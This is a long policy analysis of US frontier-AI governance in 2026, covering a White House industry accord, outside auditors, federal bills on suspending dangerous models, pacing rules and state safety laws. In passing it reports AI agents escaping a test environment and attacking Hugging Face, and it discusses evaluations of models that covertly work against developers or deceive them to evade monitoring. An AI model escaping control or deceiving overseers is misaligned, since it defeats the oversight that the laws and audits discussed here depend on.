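Zuckerberg wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to several layers of audits and reviews, and that this should give people more confidence in the technology (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

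A better argument for the Accord than its signatories' goodwill is that developers know things about their models that regulators do not, and a law that prescribed every technical safeguard could soon be out of date. National Law Review makes this argument, and adds that managers should not be the only people who judge whether their controls work. Independent assessment lets the controls change with the technology while someone else checks the results. This is a good reason for a law to leave technical details to companies and auditors, but a weak argument against having a law at all, since a statute could require an audit and give someone the power to act on it without specifying every test.

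In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also welcomes the Accord as a path towards self-regulation, but finds it unclear when the government may step in. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) is less impressed and sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump spoke of "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

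The Accord did not address whether AI development should slow down, so both supporters and opponents of a slower pace could sign it. For Amodei, it came close to the first of his three steps, outside evaluators at every frontier developer. It did not include the second, an agreed limit on the rate of unchecked progress.

### The task force and its dates

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". According to Crowell & Moring, the force will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and critical infrastructure operators, and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI.

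Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He knows audits and board committees from running the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, during Trump's first term. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

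The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and asked the President's council of science advisers for a report on three subjects, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses;
- control of models and accountability for them.

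The third subject could include the loss of human control, which the 2025 action plan left out of its list of security risks. But David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, argued against the 90-day review in May and against the September appeal, so critics will want to know who wrote the assessment and what evidence they used. The task force's own report is due in the first half of February 2027.

Until December the Accord had no deadlines. On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

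| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for those controls into force | January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee for a first review | January 2027 |

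The dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can see in January whether a company has an auditor. The order of the steps is less reassuring, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee may also meet within weeks of the auditor's arrival, and would then have to rely mainly on what the company's own staff told it. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House wording, which says only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

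### The first auditors and their terms

Anthropic and OpenAI began choosing outside evaluators well before the deadline. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, named METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and said the company was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove some details and the evaluators can publicly object. At the highest, they also get employee-level access.

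METR has six people at the highest level. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

SecureBio is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, where the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its screening for such dangers. An independent review of that subject would be valuable, but Anthropic can decide whether to make it public. The company has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

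Accenture's role is also at an early stage. Its AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for paying them.

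OpenAI chose four organisations, including METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
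- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI performs after the main training.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, to help find and correct faults.

The first three will check OpenAI's controls, which the Accord calls for. Goodfire will publish its findings but work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a specialist contractor's.

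During the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting carried by CNA. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about what they withheld. The Accord settles none of this. It also sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a good report on one company may not mean the same as a good report on another.

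### What existing law can do

The signatories remain subject to other laws, some of which have penalties that the Accord lacks.

| Law | When someone can use it | Possible effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | After a company misleads its customers | Indirect, through the terms of an order |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | After a deliberate break-in or an attempt at one | Indirect, through fear of prosecution |
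| Product liability and negligence | Mostly after someone suffers harm | Indirect, through fear of damages |
| Defense Production Act | Before any harm | The government could claim computing power for defence work |
| Export controls | Before any harm | The government could bar foreign staff from working on a model |

The FTC can act when a company deceives customers about something that matters to them. Londono points out that this could cover a company that breaks a safety commitment it made publicly. The December dates help because it is much easier to prove that a company had no auditor on 31 December than that its controls were not "robust".

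Facebook is an example of how this works. The FTC accused the company of breaking its privacy promises, and a 2012 order required regular outside assessments for 20 years. In 2017 the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, judged Facebook's privacy controls effective, although the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had by then obtained data on tens of millions of users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order and to create an independent privacy committee of its board. So the FTC can turn a broken promise into duties much like those in the Accord and penalize a company that violates them, though Facebook's penalty came seven years after the order. This kind of enforcement would not stop a company that kept every promise in the Accord but trained a dangerous model quickly, because none of the six promised to go slowly.

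Ferguson's two positions complicate enforcement. As chair of the FTC, he would have to pursue a signatory that broke its word, but he also helped agree the dates with those companies as a vice chair of the task force.

The main federal criminal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. In the Hugging Face case, prosecutors would have to show that a person at OpenAI intended the intrusion, and carelessness by the company would not be enough. A developer that knew its agents were escaping and let them continue would have a weaker defense.

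Product liability, the protection that Sacks cited in September, lets people sue over defective products. It fits the same incident poorly, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. A victim would probably have to sue for negligence and show that the company had not taken reasonable care. The Accord might acquire some legal force in such a case. Arnold & Porter observe that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If the six largest developers all have external auditors, a judge or jury may ask why a seventh had none.

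The two laws that can be used before any harm occurs were not written to control the pace of AI. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can require a company to fill defence orders ahead of others. If a developer needed all of its 100,000 chips for a three-month training run and the Pentagon ordered computing that took up 40,000 of them, the run would take five months on the remaining 60,000. But the government would have to show that national defence required the order, and a court could object if the order's real purpose was to delay a model. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

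Export controls are quicker, as the June order against Anthropic showed. A similar order barring foreign nationals from a model still in training could force a developer to take its foreign researchers off the project, which would slow the work. But the American staff could continue, and a company could challenge the use of export law against research that never leaves the country.

### Whether a strong president is enough

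In the weeks before the Accord, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Crusade With Embarrassing Mistake*. The claim has some merit. In June his administration got both Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to their newest models, and no auditor under the Accord has comparable power.

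But both interventions concerned who could use a finished model. To act earlier, a president would have to know what a company was training, and neither the Accord nor the June review requires a company to tell him. Trump has not demanded such reports, though he could do so under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, without waiting for Congress.

This power also has few rules. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the administration's control over releases "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" that operated in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. Libertarians have a similar worry. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Londono warned that letting officials help choose who gets early access to models could make it easier to punish companies in conflict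 with the administration. Anthropic had already been in conflict with the Pentagon.

Trump is therefore right that the government has a good deal of power over these companies, especially when they want to release a model. He is less convincing when he suggests that this makes other limits unnecessary. A president's discretion protects the public only if he sees the danger in time and wants to act, and this President has said repeatedly that he does not want to slow American developers down. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted that new rules would have to come from Congress.

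## Bills in Congress on who could stop a model

When the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026, it used an export law that Congress had written for other purposes. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the move unprecedented and reported doubts about whether it was legal. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that Congress should quickly replace such improvised powers with a law, partly because Anthropic had received no due process.

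By early December, members of Congress and AI companies had proposed several laws, but Congress had passed none. The mildest would let a judge suspend a model in an emergency, and the strictest would permanently ban superintelligence.

### The main proposals

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Their June draft relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over releases, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted. The July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

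A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or another serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

The duties grow with the size of the company. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents within 72 hours. Large ones must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. Very large ones need a licensed assessor, who reports to the government at least every six months and also examines internal use. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that most kinds of reportable incident count even if no one was harmed. A model's escape from a test, like that of OpenAI's agents in July, would probably count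 as a loss of control.

Anthropic circulated its own draft privately, and Politico obtained it in October. The draft uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. But Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

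Dario Amodei's own position became stricter during the year. In his June essay, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous release, with protection against political favouritism. He thought tougher rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but did not want to get ahead of the danger. In November he outlined a law with five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises:

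1. **Risk assessments.** Developers assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much stronger model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it helps build the next one.
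5. **Pacing.** An agency such as CAISI sets capability thresholds, and no developer may train or deploy a model beyond one until safety has improved to match. The essay does not suggest any values.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Sanders and Casar | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers are covered? | Those that train with more than 10^26 operations; the largest have more duties | The largest only | Any person or company | Frontier developers |
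| Who judges the risk? | Licensed assessors and the Secretary of Commerce | Registered evaluators, Commerce and a judge | The new department | Agencies or licensed outsiders |
| Who can block what? | The Secretary: training, internal use or release | A judge: training, internal use or release | The department: release without approval; the law itself bans superintelligence | A regulator: training, internal use or release |
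| What appeal exists? | A hearing at Commerce, then the courts | The case starts in court | The sponsors' summary names none | Left open |
| What happens to state law? | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Much the same | The sponsors' summary does not mention it | States can go further in most areas |

Other proposals focus on a single stage, such as release, or a single power, such as shutdown. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a compute threshold submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Josh Gottheimer has also proposed a mandatory government review. Representative Ted Lieu wants AI systems to have "kill switches" and the government to have clear authority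 to shut down a rogue model, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from his office.

The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July could draw on the companies' expertise, but it would need a law giving it the power to stop a developer that rejected its verdict.

### One dangerous model under three laws

Suppose a very large developer has an unreleased model that its engineers use every day. On 1 March, an outside assessor concludes that the model can escape from its test environment and could soon shut down hospitals across a region.

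Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor has until 4 March to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can issue a provisional order before completing a full technical assessment, and can skip advance notice to the company if the danger is too imminent to allow it. If the company receives the order on 6 March, it must stop using the model that day or on the timetable the order sets.

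The company can request a hearing until 16 March, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The provisional order expires on 20 April at the latest, so the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons by then to keep the model switched off. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding each time.

Before a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges. Afterwards the company can sue in Washington, but the judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Ignoring the order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully ignored it could go to prison for up to ten years.

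Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator also reports within 72 hours, but the engineers can keep using the model until a judge rules. The judge could issue a temporary order without hearing the company first, according to thezvi. A longer order would be hard to get. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety laws, reads the draft as requiring Commerce to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin's analysis appears in thezvi's collection of reactions, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

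Under Anthropic's draft bill, if the Commerce Department did not act against a model, no other federal agency could suspend it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the draft does not replace export controls or other national security powers. A court might have to reconcile those two statements.

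The bill by Sanders and Casar would have barred the company from developing the model during the pause. After the pause, the company could release the model only with the department's approval. The department would supervise the removal of the model's dangerous abilities or, if the model counted as superintelligence, its destruction.

The bill by Sanders and Casar would make a company wait for permission, while the other two would let it go ahead until someone intervenes. This difference matters most when officials are slow, unsure or unwilling to act. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the federal government, including the President, could use only that Act to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from another improvised order, but it would leave no federal alternative if the Secretary, who works for the President, refused to act.

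If the assessor found a serious weakness but no imminent danger, the FRONTIER Act would give the company 14 days to describe how it planned to address it. The assessor would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was enough. The company could keep using and training the model in the meantime.

### The wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can work on its successor, to give people time to study it. This is the most direct limit on the pace of development in any of the company proposals, and he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

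The wait would not stop work on the next model, because people and older models could continue. Its effect therefore depends on how much faster the new model makes the work. Suppose that building a successor takes 180 days with the old model's help:

| With the new model, the work goes | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 144 days | 156 days | 162 days |
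| Twice as fast | 90 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| Ten times as fast | 18 days | 72 days | 99 days |

In the middle row, the old model completes half the work during a 90-day wait. The new one finishes the other half in 45 days, for a total of 135. The delay equals the wait multiplied by 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* is how many times faster the new model makes the work.

The proposal would therefore slow development slightly when AI helps only a little with research, and a great deal once AI could do most of the work. It would also use up less of a national lead than a rule that stopped all work on the next model for three months. But it would still let progress speed up. In the example, a company that now needs 180 days could do the work in 99, and even an almost infinitely fast new model would produce about four generations a year. For this reason, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, called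 the waiting periods "too fast" in remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Checking the rule would require access to a company's internal systems. Embedded evaluators could look at which employees and programs were allowed to use the new model, compare that with the computing logs and interview researchers. They would also have to know when the company had finished training the model, because the period set by the rule would begin then.

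A company that wanted to get around the rule would have several ways to try:

- **Small steps.** The wait applies only to a much more capable model. Five versions, each 15% better than the last, would together double a model's performance, although no single step might count as large.
- **An early start.** The company could use an unfinished version of the model for research before the clock started.
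- **The safety exemption.** Tools that find faults in a training program help with both safety and capability.
- **Copying.** The new model could teach its methods to an older one that was free to work.

Legislators could close some of these gaps by measuring improvement against the last model that completed its wait, counting unfinished versions, and borrowing the FRONTIER Act's rule on models trained on another model's outputs. The safety exemption is harder to fix. It keeps the wait from delaying the research that the wait is meant to make time for, but it requires an evaluator to judge each project's real purpose.

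The Institute for Progress prefers to set thresholds for dangerous automation in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing development outweigh the drawbacks, but they want the government to prepare now so that it has the choice later.

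### The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, control over prices, limits on rival products and, most relevant here, barriers to new competitors. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

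An industry tends to get its way because each company has more at stake than each customer. If a rule brings five companies $1 billion in total and costs 100 million customers $10 each, the companies have good reason to hire lobbyists, while few customers will read the bill.

Fixed costs can keep competitors out without a formal ban. Suppose audits, lawyers and reports cost any developer $30 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion, but 10% for one that earns $300 million. The large company might welcome a rule that imposed these costs, even if it paid more in total than the small one.

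Some evidence fits this suspicion. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). In July, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to agreeing on a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, Newsquawk reported, citing Punchbowl. The dispute was apparently over whether the Commerce Department should have continuing power to seek injunctions.

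David Sacks has attacked federal approval as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that register cars and license drivers, which Americans associate with long queues. The comparison fits the bill by Sanders and Casar fairly well, since a developer would have to wait for approval. It fits the FRONTIER Act less well, because large developers would only have to register, pay a fee and file a statement about their ownership and contacts before developing a model. They would not need permission for each release.

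The bills address the problem of fixed costs mainly by exempting smaller companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer is "very large" only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For "large" developers, the thresholds are $50 million and $1 billion. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the bill covered only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Rep. Obernolte's office.

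He is right about the most expensive duties, but the thresholds leave a gap. A company has to exceed both, so one that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would not count as large. It would have to report incidents and obey emergency orders, but not hire an auditor or publish a safety framework. Anthropic's June framework would cover any company with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That rule is better because a model's danger does not depend on whether its developer has customers.

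The legal wait would apply to Anthropic too, and it would most set back the company whose new model speeds up research the most. Given the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, it could be one of the companies that lose most. This is hard to reconcile with the suspicion, held by some of Amodei's critics, that he also wants the wait so that Anthropic can catch up.

The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam makes a better objection, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this through written reasons, hearings, notice to Congress and court review. Those safeguards would let a company challenge an abusive order, but they would do little about an official who went easy on a favoured company, because if the Secretary never issued an order, there would be none to appeal against.

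### Who pays the evaluators

Private evaluators can also compromise the independence of a regulator that relies on them. Anthropic's draft would let a developer choose its evaluator and pay it directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to register with Commerce but would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to prevent this "evaluator shopping".

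Critics also allege that the evaluators Anthropic uses are too close to it, and some have had ties to the company. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until 2024. But METR sharply criticised Anthropic's risk report in October, which is some evidence of its independence. Accenture has a current financial connection to Anthropic, because the two companies plan to invest in evaluation work together.

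The FRONTIER Act has stricter rules. Neither a large developer nor its annual auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The licensed assessors of very large developers must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose where their money comes from. Accenture would have to persuade the Commerce Department that it met that standard despite its investment.

Commerce would also have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. Assessors would have reason to be strict, because approving a careless client could end their business. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the assessors were still independent.

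One remaining weakness is that a very large developer would still choose its own assessor, though only from those with a licence. Another is that people harmed in a catastrophe could not sue the assessor unless they proved wilful misconduct, so a careless assessor would lose at most its licence. This immunity may be necessary to attract assessors, since damages after a catastrophe could bankrupt almost any firm, but it makes Commerce's supervision more important.

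### The charge that the plans are too weak

Other critics think the proposals would not restrict the most dangerous work. Mother Jones objects that Anthropic's draft would not let the government block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or block one because of fraud, however much money people lost. Cimino replied that the company had taken the threshold from California law, but conceded that it was probably time to reconsider it.

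thezvi argues that even the attack on Hugging Face would not have reached the threshold. That is not certain, because what matters is the harm officials can foresee, not the harm a model has already done. A harmless escape could reveal a danger worth billions. The requirement that the danger be imminent is probably the bigger obstacle, since officials would have to show that a disaster was close before they had seen one.

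Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects AI to cure major diseases could therefore defend a considerable chance of disaster. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them, even if better methods made smaller models just as dangerous.

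The bill would also take effect slowly. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due around September 2027. Very large developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor, so some might not have one until September 2028. The emergency power has no such delay, but until those developers hired assessors, the Secretary might have to use it without an assessor's warning.

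Amodei's principles go further, but their effect would depend on who enforced them. thezvi doubts that risk assessments and tests would have much effect, because the major developers already do them and could write the reports to suit themselves. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that judging models one at a time cannot work, because nobody can reliably tell what a model might later do. They fear "safety-washing", in which companies continue as before but with official approval.

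That criticism applies to most of these proposals, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods support it. But testing can still be useful, since tests revealed Mythos's hacking ability before its release. The more reasonable conclusion is that a failed test should be enough to stop a model, even though passing wouldn't prove it safe.

Even a ban that avoids the need to judge every model requires someone to recognise a forbidden one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, that could include models already on sale. Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds people across most domains. Depending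 on the definition, the bill could ban a future technology or much of the present industry. The bill would also direct the government to seek a worldwide ban, because an American law alone would not stop a Chinese developer.

Anthropic's conduct has made some critics doubt its good faith. Its draft federal bill would override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, thought the draft was weaker than both the framework and some existing state laws. In October, Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In November he praised Amodei's new essay but pointed out that the draft, the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted, did not attempt what the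 essay proposed.

Cimino says the draft restated older ideas for a few congressional offices that had asked to see them, and that Anthropic will narrow the draft's effect on state law. Amodei has since promised to make the five principles one of his top priorities. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publicly supporting a bill that contains those principles.

Sacks and Le Pogam worry about regulatory capture in which large companies want strict rules that would burden their rivals. Anthropic's draft raises the opposite possibility, that a mild federal law could protect a large company from stricter rules elsewhere. Stigler's theory allows for both, but the evidence for the second is better because critics can point to particular clauses.

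### After the November elections

LegiScan records no action on the FRONTIER Act since 23 July, when the House referred it to two committees. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI bills, but Congress then left Washington for the campaign. The Los Angeles Times gave Sanders and Casar's bill little chance in a Republican Congress, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it. Nobody had introduced Anthropic's draft, and Amodei's five principles were not yet a bill.

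Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The midterm elections on 3 November improved the prospects for stronger rules. In October, thezvi expected at least the House to change hands, and Common Dreams described the result as a Democratic landslide. In the FRONTIER Act, Democrats accepted limits on state law, which most of their party opposes, to win Republican support. With more seats, Democrats can ask for more in return or drop those limits. The timing of Anthropic's draft alarmed its critics because they saw the last weeks of the old Congress as the best chance to override state laws with few concessions.

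Trump can still veto any bill the new Congress passes, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A binding limit would therefore need either many Republican votes or the support of Trump, who has repeatedly refused to slow the companies down.

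## Limits from states, courts and voters

A state can limit AI companies without a vote in Congress or the President's signature. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models operate in all three states. California's and New York's laws require companies to publish and report information, but neither lets an official stop a model.

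### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a report with each new frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The company may publish it on the day of release, so no government official has to read it before the model is released.

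Every frontier developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
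- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could count only as the last kind of event, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it wasn't that either.

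Only the Attorney General can sue for a fine, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The Attorney General can also seek a fine when a company breaks its own safety framework, but the company can rewrite the framework.

SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities about a serious danger, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who trains models may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

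Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opponents by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, and much of the wording is the same. The main differences are in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*:

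| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement and renew it at least every two years |
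| Power to stop a model because it is dangerous | None | None |

Under New York's registration rule, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and includes nothing about whether its models are safe. A company that failed to file would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any other penalty. New York can expand its law more easily than California can, because a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

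New York weakened its law too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment.

Illinois then adopted a requirement that California had dropped, that AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of the three state laws to require these audits. They start in January 2028. Most of the act's duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the state's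 House passed the bill unanimously and its Senate nearly unanimously. The votes suggest that such rules no longer divide the parties much at state level.

### The attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration opposed all of this. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In November Trump publicly tried again, writing that without "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, "China will easily catch us in the AI race", according to The Santa Clarita Valley Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026).

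His executive order followed on 11 December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws they think obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The American Bazaar mentions a federal task force for these challenges.

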